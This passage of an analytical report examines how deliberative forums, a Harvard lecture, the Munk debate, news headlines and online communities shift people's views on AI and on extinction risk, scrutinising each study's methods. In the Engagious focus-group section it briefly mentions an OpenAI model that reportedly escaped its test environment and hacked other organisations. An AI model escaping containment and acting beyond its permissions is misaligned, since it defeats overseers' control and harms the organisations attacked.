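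Other worries eased or barely changed. In every country, fewer people thought chatbots would make students lose their ability to think critically, although the American share fell by only 0.7 percentage points. Agreement that chatbots spread fake news dropped from 40.8 to 32.4 per cent in Brazil but hardly changed elsewhere.

Some answers also reflect new knowledge more than fear. Chatbots do pick up biases from their training data, so a person who comes to agree that they do is better informed, whether or not it troubles her.

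Participants became stricter about some practices and more relaxed about others. In the United States, opposition to chatbots using people's past conversations without telling them rose from 35.7 to 51.8 per cent. But support for chatbots using past conversations when users knew about it and could delete their history also rose, from 67.3 to 78 per cent. The share of Americans who wanted a chatbot to remind users with every answer that it was a bot fell from 33.6 to 19 per cent, while more people preferred an occasional reminder or a single notice at registration.

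### How much of the change came from deliberating

In Norway, a control group makes it fairly clear that the event changed people's minds. The evidence from the Meta forums is weaker. The table of positive impact shows only participants' views, although the forums had 1,108 controls in 2023 and another 1,033 in 2024. For the 2025 forum, the lab's report compares participants with controls before the event but not afterwards. The Norwegian controls barely changed, which gives some reason to think that much of the rise in the Meta forums would remain after a comparison with controls. But the Norwegian controls answered different questions, in a different country and before chatbots were in the news every day.

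A percentage can also rise without anyone changing an existing opinion. If 10 per cent of a group has no opinion at first and later splits evenly between positive and negative, both shares rise by 5 points, which is more than the American rise of 4.6 points in 2023. Something similar happened when the 2025 participants considered whether governments should decide how people use AI glasses in public. Support rose by 7.3 points, but the share without an opinion fell by 7.4 and the average rating hardly changed.

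The evidence that participants turned against having no rules in public is stronger. Opposition rose by 16.6 points, while the share without an opinion fell by 7.9. Even if that entire drop went to opposition, more than half the rise must have come from participants who had previously held a different opinion. The average rating also fell, from 4.24 to 3.20.

Some participants also tried a chatbot for the first time between the two surveys. In 2023, the share of Americans who had ever used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot rose from 59.5 to 71.3 per cent, and it rose in the other three countries too. Trying a chatbot may have impressed people more than anything they heard in the discussion.

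At the 2025 event, an AI-assisted platform managed the queue of speakers, encouraged quiet people to talk and intervened if anyone was uncivil, while a chatbot answered questions about the briefing papers. More than half of the American participants used the chatbot. They were asked about the benefits of AI after it had helped them for a weekend, or at least several hours, which may have made their answers more favorable.

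Low attendance may also have skewed the comparison with the control group. YouGov, which recruited the 2023 samples, interviewed 16,344 panel members, and about a third said they were interested in taking part. The organisers invited 3,974 of these people, but only 38.9 per cent came. Of the interested people assigned to the control group, 73.8 per cent completed the final survey. Even if the two groups were alike at the start, those who attended may have been keener on AI or on discussion than the controls who completed the survey. Chang and colleagues nevertheless call their weighted results "generalizable to the general population". Weighting can correct for having too few young people or too many graduates, but not for losing people who found the subject dull or unpleasant.

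It is also unclear how well participants understood the technology by the end. In 2025 the share of American participants who could identify an accurate description of frontier AI (the most advanced systems) rose from 51.2 to 78.7 per cent, and the share who knew what a hallucination is (a false answer that a chatbot presents as fact) rose from 38.4 to 55 per cent. But only 47.2 per cent could say how AI models learn, up from 40 per cent, and 13.4 per cent knew what kind of data language models use, hardly more than before. This may be enough knowledge to decide whether people's glasses should be allowed to record strangers, but it would be a poor basis for judging whether engineers can control a system more capable than themselves.

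### Who pays and who chooses the subject

Meta focused its forums on what it wanted to learn. It chose the four countries for the 2023 forum, all of which have many Meta users. The forum on wearables covered a type of product that Meta sells. The published proposals gave participants options for who should control AI glasses and when the glasses should record, but not the option of keeping them off the market.

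In November 2025, Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash took part in a forum on AI agents with 503 people from the United States and India. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's announcement, *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In on the Future*, the companies planned to gather feedback on questions the industry was already considering. This is a sensible way to improve a product, but it leaves out questions the industry does not want to consider.

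There is little sign that sponsorship made participants tell the companies what they wanted to hear. In the Meta forum, opposition to glasses that record automatically, without involving the wearer, rose from 54.7 to 72.7 per cent. Only 23.9 per cent wanted companies to decide how people use the glasses in public. Outside advisers checked the briefing materials, and the platform gave everyone a chance to speak. Still, one in five American participants agreed that the platform sometimes tried to influence their group's opinions.

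The best argument for company involvement is that companies can act on the results. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* warns that firms may otherwise overlook ordinary people's ethical concerns as they compete and pursue profit. But a company that listens has little obligation to change anything unless it has promised to. South Korea's president said in advance that he would respect the vote on the Shin-Kori reactors. Neither Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, which announced the findings on agents, nor Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* includes a promise to adopt any of the findings. Cohere's chief AI officer said that participants' views underscored the importance of "our key focus areas", which suggests that the company heard mainly support for its existing plans.

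Campaigners and their critics argue about whether deliberation raises or lowers alarm, but sponsors may also care about whether it increases adoption. Rose, who now works on AI at IBM, expects public participation to ease anxiety and boost adoption. Chatbot use grew during the 2023 forum, which fits his prediction about adoption. The forum did not test his prediction about anxiety, because a question about AI's positive impact does not measure anxiety.

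### From products to catastrophe

The forum on agents came closest to discussing loss of control over AI, though on a very small scale. Participants were happy for agents to do repetitive or low-risk tasks but wary of letting them handle complex medical or financial ones. They became more open to the riskier uses if the agent had to meet conditions, such as getting the user's approval before completing an action.

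In October 2025 Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab also held a Deliberative Poll on AI regulation. The lab's report, *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, lists 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 people nationally and 67 in Colorado. The participants considered proposals from a Colorado consumer law, including the legal duties of firms that develop or use AI to make decisions about work, health care and housing. The law covers algorithms that make predictions about people, not generative AI.

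None of these events took human extinction or permanent loss of control as its subject, so they don't show that discussing those dangers would also leave people more optimistic. Most participants could picture an AI agent paying a bill, and requiring it to ask permission first would address an obvious worry. People who fear superintelligence doubt that such a requirement would constrain it, and experts called to reassure an assembly would disagree with each other. Participants might come away more alarmed, as the British recruits did, or decide that the danger was too speculative to act on.

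In a useful test, the organisers would ask participants and controls the same questions about the chance of catastrophe, how worried they are and how urgently governments should act. They would also ask about present harms such as fraud and discrimination. They could give some groups briefing papers by Yudkowsky's allies and other groups papers by his critics, to measure how much the choice of experts affects the answers.

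### A global assembly on the pace of AI

Deliberation appeals to people who think polls can't settle what to do about AI. Frazier (2026) writes in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance* that popular demand for regulation has surged, but that it remains an open question what kind of regulation is needed and who should impose it. In *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, Patel and Wilson (2025) hoped that a global assembly could bring public voices into a debate that had few of them. The assembly was then being set up and would deal first with climate change. The campaign Citizens' Track on AI wants local assemblies and global deliberation to become part of international AI governance.

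Landemore and Tang's proposal of September 2026 is more ambitious, because their assembly would help set the pace of AI development. They published it eleven days after Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower progress and promised to give independent evaluators continuing access to his company's systems. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours. But Landemore and Tang point out that the companies cannot simply agree to slow down, because the American and Chinese governments each fear giving the other an advantage, and American companies cite China as a reason not to accept binding rules.

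They compare the situation to a stag hunt, a problem game theorists take from Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but each can catch a hare alone. Everyone prefers a share of the stag, so a hunter chases a hare only if he stops trusting the others.

An example with invented numbers shows how much a laboratory must trust its rivals before it slows down. Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 4 to each laboratory, racing is worth 3 whatever rivals do, and slowing down while any rival races is worth 0. If p is the chance that all rivals slow down, slowing down is worth 4p on average, so it is better than racing only if p is above 75 per cent. A laboratory that is 90 per cent confident in each rival should therefore slow down if it has one rival, but not if it has five who decide independently, because the chance that all five slow down is 0.9⁵,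 or 59 per cent.

Landemore and Tang conclude that the players need assurance more than coercion. Assurance requires a way to verify what each laboratory is doing and a witness whom all sides believe. Evaluators who are hired by the laboratories and apply the laboratories' own definitions of danger would not reassure a rival government, but an assembly that represented humanity and was independent of both laboratories and governments might.

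Whether AI development is a stag hunt depends on how dangerous the players think it is. Suppose racing is worth 5 if nothing goes wrong and 0 if it ends in disaster. With a 40 per cent chance of disaster, racing is worth 3, as in the example above. With a 10 per cent chance it is worth 4.5, which is more than the shared slowdown, so a laboratory would race even if it trusted its rivals completely. In this example, assurance can work only on players who put the chance of disaster above 20 per cent. An assembly might help competitors who already fear disaster to trust each other, but somebody would first have to convince the other competitors that the danger is serious.

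The assembly would also need a mandate. Members chosen by lot may resemble the world's population, but nobody elected them or could vote them out. The Nation's *Can We Save Democracy?*, a review of Landemore's book on replacing elected politicians, accuses her of trying to save democracy by "wringing the democracy out of it". A global assembly that only advised governments would be easier to defend, but governments could ignore it.

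Choosing the experts would be harder than choosing the members. Most people could not judge for themselves whether a laboratory had kept to a safe pace, so they would rely on specialists, who disagree about how large the danger is and how useful the tests for it are. Even a panel with one speaker from each side would not satisfy both Weiss-Blatt and ControlAI. An assembly that chose some of its own witnesses would be more independent, but it would still need advice about whom to call.

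Money and technology could also give companies influence over the result. Noema's *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It’s Too Late* suggests that the heads of AI companies may be best placed to run a global deliberation, since they could use their models to ask hundreds of millions of people the same question in a week. This would solve the practical problem of reaching so many people, but it would also give the companies control over the questions, the translation and the summary of the answers, which is hard to reconcile with an assembly whose value lies in its independence from them.

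In Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore wrote that a worldwide process of in-person meetings would be the right approach if there were a few years to spare, but feared that there might not be. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that an assembly could meet before an emergency to set the limits within which officials may act, then review afterwards whether they had acted legitimately. Citizens would judge what risks and powers they are willing to accept, a task that suits them better than estimating the chance of extinction. This would work only if officials agreed to the limits before the emergency.

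## What happens to people who hear the case that AI could be catastrophic?

The deliberations about chatbots and smart glasses did not focus on human extinction, but researchers have studied how people react to the argument that AI could cause it in other settings, including a public lecture, a staged debate and online experiments with news stories. People usually rate the danger higher immediately after hearing the argument, but the changes are mostly modest, and few of the studies had a control group.

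### An hour at Harvard

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone. On 11 March 2026 Soares presented it at a public event at Harvard University. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then took questions for about 35 minutes from Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, and for another 13 from the audience. Kestin raised counterarguments, such as that language models may understand human values better than other kinds of AI because they learn from human writing.

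*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares anonymous surveys taken before and after an event that about 180 people attended. Both surveys could be matched for 89 of them. The main question was how likely future advances in AI are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that nobody outside the AI companies does much to impede them. People chose one of seven ranges, from "under 5%" to "above 95%".

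After the event, 29 people chose a higher range, 6 chose a lower one and 54 did not change. If the 35 who changed had been equally likely to move up or down, 29 or more would have moved up only about once in 17,000 times, so the tilt towards higher estimates is very unlikely to be luck.

The mean, which Kestin and Soares calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. The median moved from the 40–60 range to the 60–80 range, which the paper reports as a rise from 50 to 70 per cent. The median rose about three times as much as the mean because people chose between ranges, so it could only move by a whole range. The median of 89 answers is the 45th when they are ranked by size. At most 44 people can have put the risk at 60 per cent or more before the event, and at least 45 did afterwards, so a single person crossing that line could have moved the median by 20 points.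 More people probably crossed it, but the mean is a better guide to how far the audience moved.

People who said they had known little about the subject moved most.

| Earlier familiarity with the argument | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Mean change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 0 | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 12 | 3 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 1 | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0 | 2 | −4 |

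(One more person had heard nothing about it before, and also chose a higher range.)

All the groups gave similar estimates at the start. The event raised the average, and by the end people with less experience of the subject tended to give higher estimates than people with more, so the newcomers were not catching up with better-informed people.

The newcomers may have heard good arguments that the others had already taken into account, or they may have been easier to persuade because they didn't know the replies. The survey cannot distinguish these explanations, and it asked about earlier familiarity only after the event, when people who had just changed their minds might underestimate how much they had known. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have got more out of the counterarguments, but only two people chose a lower range, so there is very little to explain.

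The share of the audience who were "very" or "completely" confident in their estimate also rose, from 17 to 28 per cent, and people who raised their estimates tended to become more confident. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people were updating their beliefs rather than becoming confused. That seems right, but people can become more confident in a false belief as easily as in a true one, especially after listening to one of its best advocates for an hour.

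This audience was unusual. Before Soares spoke, 93 per cent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70 per cent of American voters in a 2023 poll that used the same wording and about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. People who buy tickets or give up an evening for a talk with that title are probably more open to its message than most.

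There was no control group either. That matters less over an hour than over several months, because the news can't have changed much. Social pressure is a bigger worry, since people answered the questions again just after Soares had made his case to them in person. Anonymity would have reduced the pressure without removing it. Another 40 people completed only the first survey, and some of them may have left early because they were unimpressed. Nobody checked whether the higher estimates lasted until the following week. Soares also co-wrote both the book and the study, in addition to giving the talk.

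It is as hard to tell here as anywhere else whether the audience moved towards the evidence or away from it. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers answering a similar question gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. But that survey did not tell them to assume AI development would go largely unimpeded. Someone who puts the risk at 57 per cent in that case, but thinks there is an even chance that governments will step in and remove the danger, would put the overall risk at about 28 per cent. The Harvard audience was still far more worried than the researchers, though the gap was smaller than the difference between the raw figures.

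### When opponents share the stage

Kestin put objections to Soares, but nobody was on stage to defend them. A sold-out hall in Toronto had heard both sides argued on 22 June 2023. According to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* (2023), Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argued that AI research and development poses an existential threat, while Yann LeCun of Meta and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute argued that it does not.

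At the start of the Munk debate on AI risk, 67 per cent of the audience voted for the motion and 33 per cent against, and 92 per cent said they might change their minds. The voting system broke down at the end, so the organisers collected the final votes by email. Karl von Wendt's *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023) reports a first result of 61 per cent for and 39 per cent against. According to a comment on his post, the organisers later changed this to 64 and 36. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a 3-point swing and a win for LeCun and Mitchell, who argued against the motion.

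The win was small, and a difference in who answered the email could have produced the whole swing. The number of people who answered is unknown. If nobody changed their mind, but 50 per cent of the motion's supporters and 57 per cent of its opponents replied, the result would be 64 to 36.

Even if everyone had voted twice, a 3-point swing would not mean that LeCun and Mitchell were more persuasive. A side that starts with two-thirds of the audience has more people to lose, so it can lose ground even when both teams are equally persuasive. If one in ten people on each side had switched, the motion would have lost 6.7 points and gained 3.3, leaving it at 63.6 per cent, which also rounds to 64.

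Munk Debates (2023) also announced that "only 3 percent" of the audience had changed their opinions, which confuses the net swing with the number of people who switched. With the same voters at both ends, anywhere from 3 to 69 per cent could have changed sides. (In the extreme case, 36 of every 100 people leave the motion and all 33 of its opponents join it.)

A yes-or-no vote can also miss changes in how likely listeners think a catastrophe is. According to von Wendt, Tegmark thought a chance above 10 per cent was enough to worry about, while LeCun compared the risk to that of an asteroid wiping out humanity. By Tegmark's standard, a listener whose estimate fell from 60 to 15 per cent during the debate could have voted for the motion both times.

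Von Wendt thinks Bengio and Tegmark had much the better arguments. He suspects, though he calls this highly speculative, that LeCun did well partly because he seemed to be in the middle. LeCun accepted that superintelligence was possible but trusted engineers to keep it under control, while Mitchell dismissed the idea as science fiction. If von Wendt is right, adding an extreme speaker to a panel could change which view sounds moderate without adding any evidence.

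Two-sided debate can also favour the more worried side. Vice's *How to turn people cynical about artificial intelligence* describes an earlier debate on the motion "Don't Trust The Promises of Artificial Intelligence". Support rose from 30 to 59 per cent, opposition fell from 41 to 30, and the undecided share fell from 29 to 11. However, distrusting AI's promises is very different from expecting extinction, and many in the audience were undecided at the start.

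The email problem at least has a simple solution. The Soho Forum, another debate series, counts only people who vote both times, as Gene Epstein explains in *Note from Gene Epstein About the Voting Results*. But Epstein admits that people can still game the vote by pretending to be undecided at the start, so that they get counted as converts to the side they already supported.

### What a news story does

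Most people who hear about extinction from AI come across it in an article or a video. The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to raise awareness of such dangers, tested several. *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication to the American and Dutch Public*, by Alexia Georgiadis, reports results from 500 people recruited in December 2022, in ten groups of 50. They estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century before and after reading or watching something about it. The average estimate rose from 13.5 to 20.3 per cent.

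In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory repeated the exercise with 350 Americans and seven news items, and added a separate question about how concerned people were, on a scale from 0 to 10. Average concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points, depending on the item. Yudkowsky's *Time* article calling for a shutdown raised the average estimate of the chance of extinction by 11 percentage points, more than any other item. But it raised concern by 1.3 points, slightly less than items from *The Economist* and CNN did. With only 50 people per item, the ranking could easily be due to chance.

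Participants in both studies could easily guess what result the researchers hoped for, because they answered a question about extinction, read an article about extinction, and answered the same question again a few minutes later. Neither study had a control group that answered the question before and after reading about something else.

Hoes and Gilardi ran a much better test in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They recruited 10,800 people for three online experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 3,000 Americans and Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants saw five headlines, each with a short opening text, about existential risks, immediate harms or the benefits of AI. A control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* to keep the quality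 of the writing the same across topics.

They mainly wanted to test the complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. If it does, people who read the extinction headlines should have rated bias, misinformation and lost jobs as less serious than the control group did. The table shows how much the headlines changed average ratings.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
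|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
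| Impact of immediate harms if they happen | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the chance of seeing an effect at least as large as the one observed if the headlines did nothing. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values upwards because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if the headlines did nothing, 69 tests at the usual threshold of 0.05 would produce three or four false positives on average.

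The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but only by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not reliably lower any rating of immediate harms. In May, people who saw the headlines thought those harms would matter less if they happened, which was the only sign of distraction, but this effect disappeared in the larger June experiment. Based on the unadjusted p-value for June, a fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale looks unlikely. The difference between the two experiments is large enough to be hard to attribute to chance. Each participant rated one randomly chosen immediate harm in May but all of them in June, which may explain it.

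The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further, arguing that concern about one danger from AI tends to go with concern about others. The February experiment supports this, since reading about extinction also made people think AI more capable of immediate harm. In June that effect was smaller and no longer statistically significant. The experiments are better evidence that reading about extinction doesn't distract people from immediate harms than that it makes them more worried about those harms.

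The experiments also measured beliefs more than worry. Participants rated what AI could do, how likely it was and how much it would matter, and a person can change all three ratings without becoming more worried. The results therefore don't rule out a finite pool of worry, although research on COVID-19 and climate change gave that idea little support. An experiment with headlines also can't establish what happens in parliaments and foundations. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI systems as if they were people, accepts the result as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open whether distraction affects funding, regulation and political agendas. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI overlook documented harms.

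### Which danger would make people act?

Convincing people that AI could be catastrophic may not be enough to make them act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that warnings of extinction are a poor way to mobilise the public because people avoid reminders of death, have trouble imagining exponential growth, and pay more attention to dangers that resemble something in their own lives. It recommends that campaigners talk about jobs and children instead, and use the resulting political pressure to get rules that also reduce catastrophic risks.

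An October 2025 survey of 1,063 Americans tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. Each person saw 15 random sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best overall, followed by messages about children. Those about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, while those about inequality, mental health and existential risk did badly. Existential risk had the lowest average and ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, though people aged 18 to 24 put it fourth out of six.

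Forced choices are good at ranking messages because people can't give everything the same high score, but the ranking is only relative. It could have been the same whether all 18 messages or none of them would have persuaded someone to write to a legislator. The study had no control group and didn't count letters or signatures. In their own focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people who cared a lot about their jobs rarely connected this with politics and often felt it was up to them to retrain. So the theme that ranked first may not be the one that gets people to act.

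It is also doubtful that people reject warnings of extinction to protect themselves from the thought of death. Hoes and Gilardi found that such headlines made catastrophe seem more plausible, and research on fear appeals found no reliable backfire effect. A simpler explanation is that people accept the warning but find it less gripping than the threat to their salary, and carry on as usual.

ControlAI talks only about extinction because it fears that a broader message would lead to weak laws. Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for campaigning and advocacy organisations, are betting that worry about jobs can lead to strong ones. Their survey suggests that jobs would get more people's attention, but it cannot show what those people would then demand.

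Some campaigners may not have to choose between talking about current harms and future catastrophes. In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious ran focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women, who reacted to messages about AI risk as they heard them. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with current problems such as jobs, privacy and harm to children, then describing an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked other organisations, and ending with future catastrophes. According to Engagious, this sequence appealed to all four groups. The reverse order might have appealed just as much, which could be tested by randomly assigning people to hear different versions.

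Alarmed people can also support action that few campaigners would welcome. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* describes an informal experiment in which some participants read that China was about to hand control of its systems, including its military, to an advanced AI. Their imaginary advisers unanimously recommended an immediate military strike, and 38 per cent of these participants authorised it. Because the advisers were so insistent, the figure is weak evidence of what people would support in real life. Still, the result suggests that researchers should ask alarmed people what action they want, as well as whether they want any.

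Researchers know even less about how people feel afterwards. Commenting on Georgiadis's results, one reader objected to measuring the success of outreach by how many people now have a new nightmare. Someone involved in the project replied that people can handle the emotion and have a right to know, and that nobody seemed to have been very stressed. Nobody had measured how stressed people were. A survey would need to ask about both helplessness and willingness to act, since both seemed to rise in one study of *The Day After*.

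### An advocate, a debate or a weekend

An audience at Harvard became more worried after hearing one advocate, while an audience in Toronto barely changed its views after hearing two teams debate. People who deliberated in Norway and in Meta's forums became more favourable to AI. These results could be read as evidence that alarm fades as people hear more sides and have more time to think.

There are plausible reasons to expect this. An advocate chooses which arguments to make and answers the objections herself. In a debate, someone who believes the objections presses them, although the audience can still only listen. People who deliberate can question the experts and each other, and over hours or days the first impression made by a good speaker can wear off.

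But the events differed in almost every other way too. The Harvard audience chose to come to a talk about extinction, while organisers recruited the participants in Norway and in Meta's forums and asked them about parole decisions or chatbots. The Toronto debate took place nearly three years before the Harvard event, when many people had only just tried ChatGPT. A random sample that deliberated about extinction might end up more worried than the Harvard audience if participants found that the experts sent to reassure them had no good answer.

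None of these studies randomly assigned people from the same population to hear an advocate, watch a debate or deliberate about the same risk. None compared a speaker who warns of extinction with an equally skilled speaker who argues that the fear is misplaced, so it is unclear whether alarm is more persuasive than reassurance or whether people move towards the view of whoever is speaking. Hoes and Gilardi used headlines about AI's benefits, but these were not rebuttals. None of the studies tested whether discussing a debate afterwards changes the effect of watching it, and none followed up with the same people a month later.

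An experiment of manageable size could cover much of this. Suppose people's estimates of the risk have a standard deviation of 25 points, and researchers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 6-point difference between two formats, about the size of the change at Harvard. They would need roughly 270 people per format, or about 1,080 to compare an advocate, a debate, a deliberation and a control group. The deliberation would need more than 270, because people in the same small group influence each other. The total could still be smaller than the 1,545 people who joined Meta's forum on chatbots in 2023.

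## Do forums devoted to AI risk make their members more alarmed?

The audience at Harvard listened to one advocate for an hour, but a regular reader of LessWrong or the Effective Altruism Forum may spend years among people who think AI could kill everyone, which leaves far more time for persuasion. People active in these communities do give high estimates of the danger, but those who already believe in it are also the most likely to join and stay. Surveys of members can't show whether persuasion or self-selection contributes more to the high estimates.

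### Votes and probabilities

On both forums, readers vote posts and comments up or down and can see the totals. Members who have earned more votes have more voting power, which gives established members extra influence over what newcomers read. A comment that corrects a senior figure can still score highly. Yudkowsky's *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* (2007) mentions that the Jehovah's Witnesses expected Armageddon in 1975, and the highest-scoring comment beneath it points out that they and their predecessors had been setting dates since 1843. Another comment scored −10, and the site hides its text unless a reader clicks on it.

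In a footnote to the essay, Yudkowsky argues that a forum has to exclude trolls and spam, and that a technical forum may have to exclude friendly people who don't know the subject. But he would think twice before ejecting an articulate troll, because someone who disagrees with everything makes mild dissenters stand out less. One commenter objected that other members might keep quiet to avoid resembling the troll. Yudkowsky admitted that the theory might not have worked well for him in practice.

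Campaigners also organise in chat groups, which usually show messages in order of arrival rather than ranking them by votes. Many people who join a campaign's chat have already decided to act, so its members may be even less typical of the public than a forum's readers.

Forum members like to put a number on the danger, which they call p(doom). *P(doom) ranges from 10% to 99% depending on who you ask*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, collected well-known people's estimates and described the philosopher Will MacAskill's 10 to 20 per cent as among the lowest in serious circles. A reader whose own estimate was 5 per cent might think she was unusually relaxed, although that was the median answer among AI researchers in 2023. Other members voted the post down, and one suggested that this was because it left out everyone below 10 per cent or above 99.

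Such numbers can also depend heavily on the form of the question. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* cited a survey in which members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages. An employee of the institute replied that experts would probably be less affected by the format because most already had views on the subject.

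One advantage of stating probabilities rather than conclusions is that others can more easily infer the evidence behind them. In the chemical spill example, the third resident hid his calming clue by saying only "dangerous". The first two clues supported a probability of 80 per cent, so if he had said 67 per cent, the fourth resident could have worked out what he had found.

### Joining, leaving and changing one's mind

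Suppose a forum has 100 members, half of whom put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent and half at 30, so that the average is 20. The average would rise to 30 if 50 newcomers who already say 50 per cent joined, if the 50 members who say 10 per cent left, or if every member raised their estimate by ten points. An annual survey that reported only the average would show the same rise in all three cases, but only in the last would the forum have made anyone more worried.

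To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to survey people when they join and continue afterward, including with those who leave. They would also need a comparison group to account for the effect of the news. People who are interested in AI but never join would be an imperfect comparison, because whatever stops them from joining may also make them less prone to alarm.

A better method would be to recruit people with some interest in AI risk and invite a random half of them to take part in a forum. Some of those invited would decline, and some of the others would find the forum on their own. Suppose 60 per cent of the invited half took part and 20 per cent of the other half, and that after a year the invited half's estimates of the danger were 2 points higher on average. If the invitation affected people only by getting them to take part, those 2 points come from the extra 40 per cent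 who did so, and taking part raised their estimates by an average of 2 ÷ 0.4, or 5 points. The researchers should also ask about worry, urgency and distress.

### Evaporative cooling

Yudkowsky's essay offers a theory of how departures could make a group more extreme. Physicists can cool a cloud of atoms by letting the fastest ones escape, which lowers the average energy of the rest. Yudkowsky suggested that something similar happens to a group after a shock such as a failed prophecy. The most sceptical members leave first, so the average belief becomes stronger even if nobody has changed their mind. Those who remain then hear fewer objections, encourage one another and may each become more fanatical. According to a commenter on *Evaporative cooling of group beliefs current example*, Russell Hardin had proposed the mechanism earlier, in a book on rational choice.

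One of Yudkowsky's examples was a mailing list for transhumanists, who want to use technology to enhance human abilities. A small group of social democrats insulted the list's libertarians until most of them quit or stopped posting, and the discussion moved to the left. He concluded that groups should be slow to expel dissenters, because once the oddest member has gone, somebody more moderate becomes the oddest.

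These are anecdotes, and the pattern the theory is meant to explain may be rarer than Yudkowsky thought. Drawing on the classic study *When Prophecy Fails*, he started from the claim that cults often come back stronger after a failed prophecy. A commenter on the essay quoted a Slate article about later research on similar groups, which found that none had responded with a zealous drive for new members and most had adjusted their beliefs only slightly.

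The theory also assumes that doubters leave faster than the most alarmed members do. On a forum about AI, some of the most alarmed may leave too, perhaps to join a campaign that does more than talk, and their departures could make the forum calmer.

Members of these communities nonetheless use the idea of evaporative cooling to discuss themselves. The title of a post on the Effective Altruism Forum on 12 December 2022 described effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, as "probably undergoing" evaporative cooling. Six days later, another post urged members to trust intuitive arguments about social phenomena less. A widely upvoted post from 2023, which also links to *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs*, offered a "tentative best guess" about how people in these circles "sometimes turn crazy". These posts are useful testimony about what worries members,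 but they can't establish how many people suffer or whether the forum is the cause.

### Borrowed beliefs

Members who trust each other may also count the same evidence more than once. The blog post *A potential problem with group epistemics* illustrates this with a question about artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks). If someone reads an essay and then defers in turn to each of four friends who have read the same essay, she has counted it five times.

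Glaeser and Sunstein (2007) argue in *Extremism and Social Learning* that people give too much weight to what others tell them when everyone relies on the same sources, when the group is unrepresentative, or when speakers want approval. They call people who do this "Credulous Bayesians". All of these conditions could easily arise on a specialist forum, but they could arise just as easily among AI engineers who all think the danger is imaginary, so the theory doesn't show that forum members are the ones who are wrong.

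### What insiders' estimates show

*Predict responses to the "existential risk from AI" survey* describes a 2021 survey that sent two questions about existential risk to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI issues. Forty-four replied. *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* reports that the median answers to the two questions were 20 and 30 per cent, and the means were about 30 and 40 per cent.

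In February 2026, 59 leading figures in AI safety who agreed to publish their answers put the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 at a median of 25 per cent and a mean of 34 per cent. Commenters on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* discussed whether memos circulated for the associated event had influenced the respondents. One of the people involved accepted that the memos had probably swayed some attendees, but thought many had completed the survey before engaging with them.

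The respondents and questions differed between these surveys, so a figure of 25 falling between 20 and 30 doesn't show that estimates held steady for five years. The respondents also weren't ordinary forum members. People usually choose a career in AI safety because they think the danger is serious, and those who stop thinking so have a good reason to leave.

### The complaint about silos

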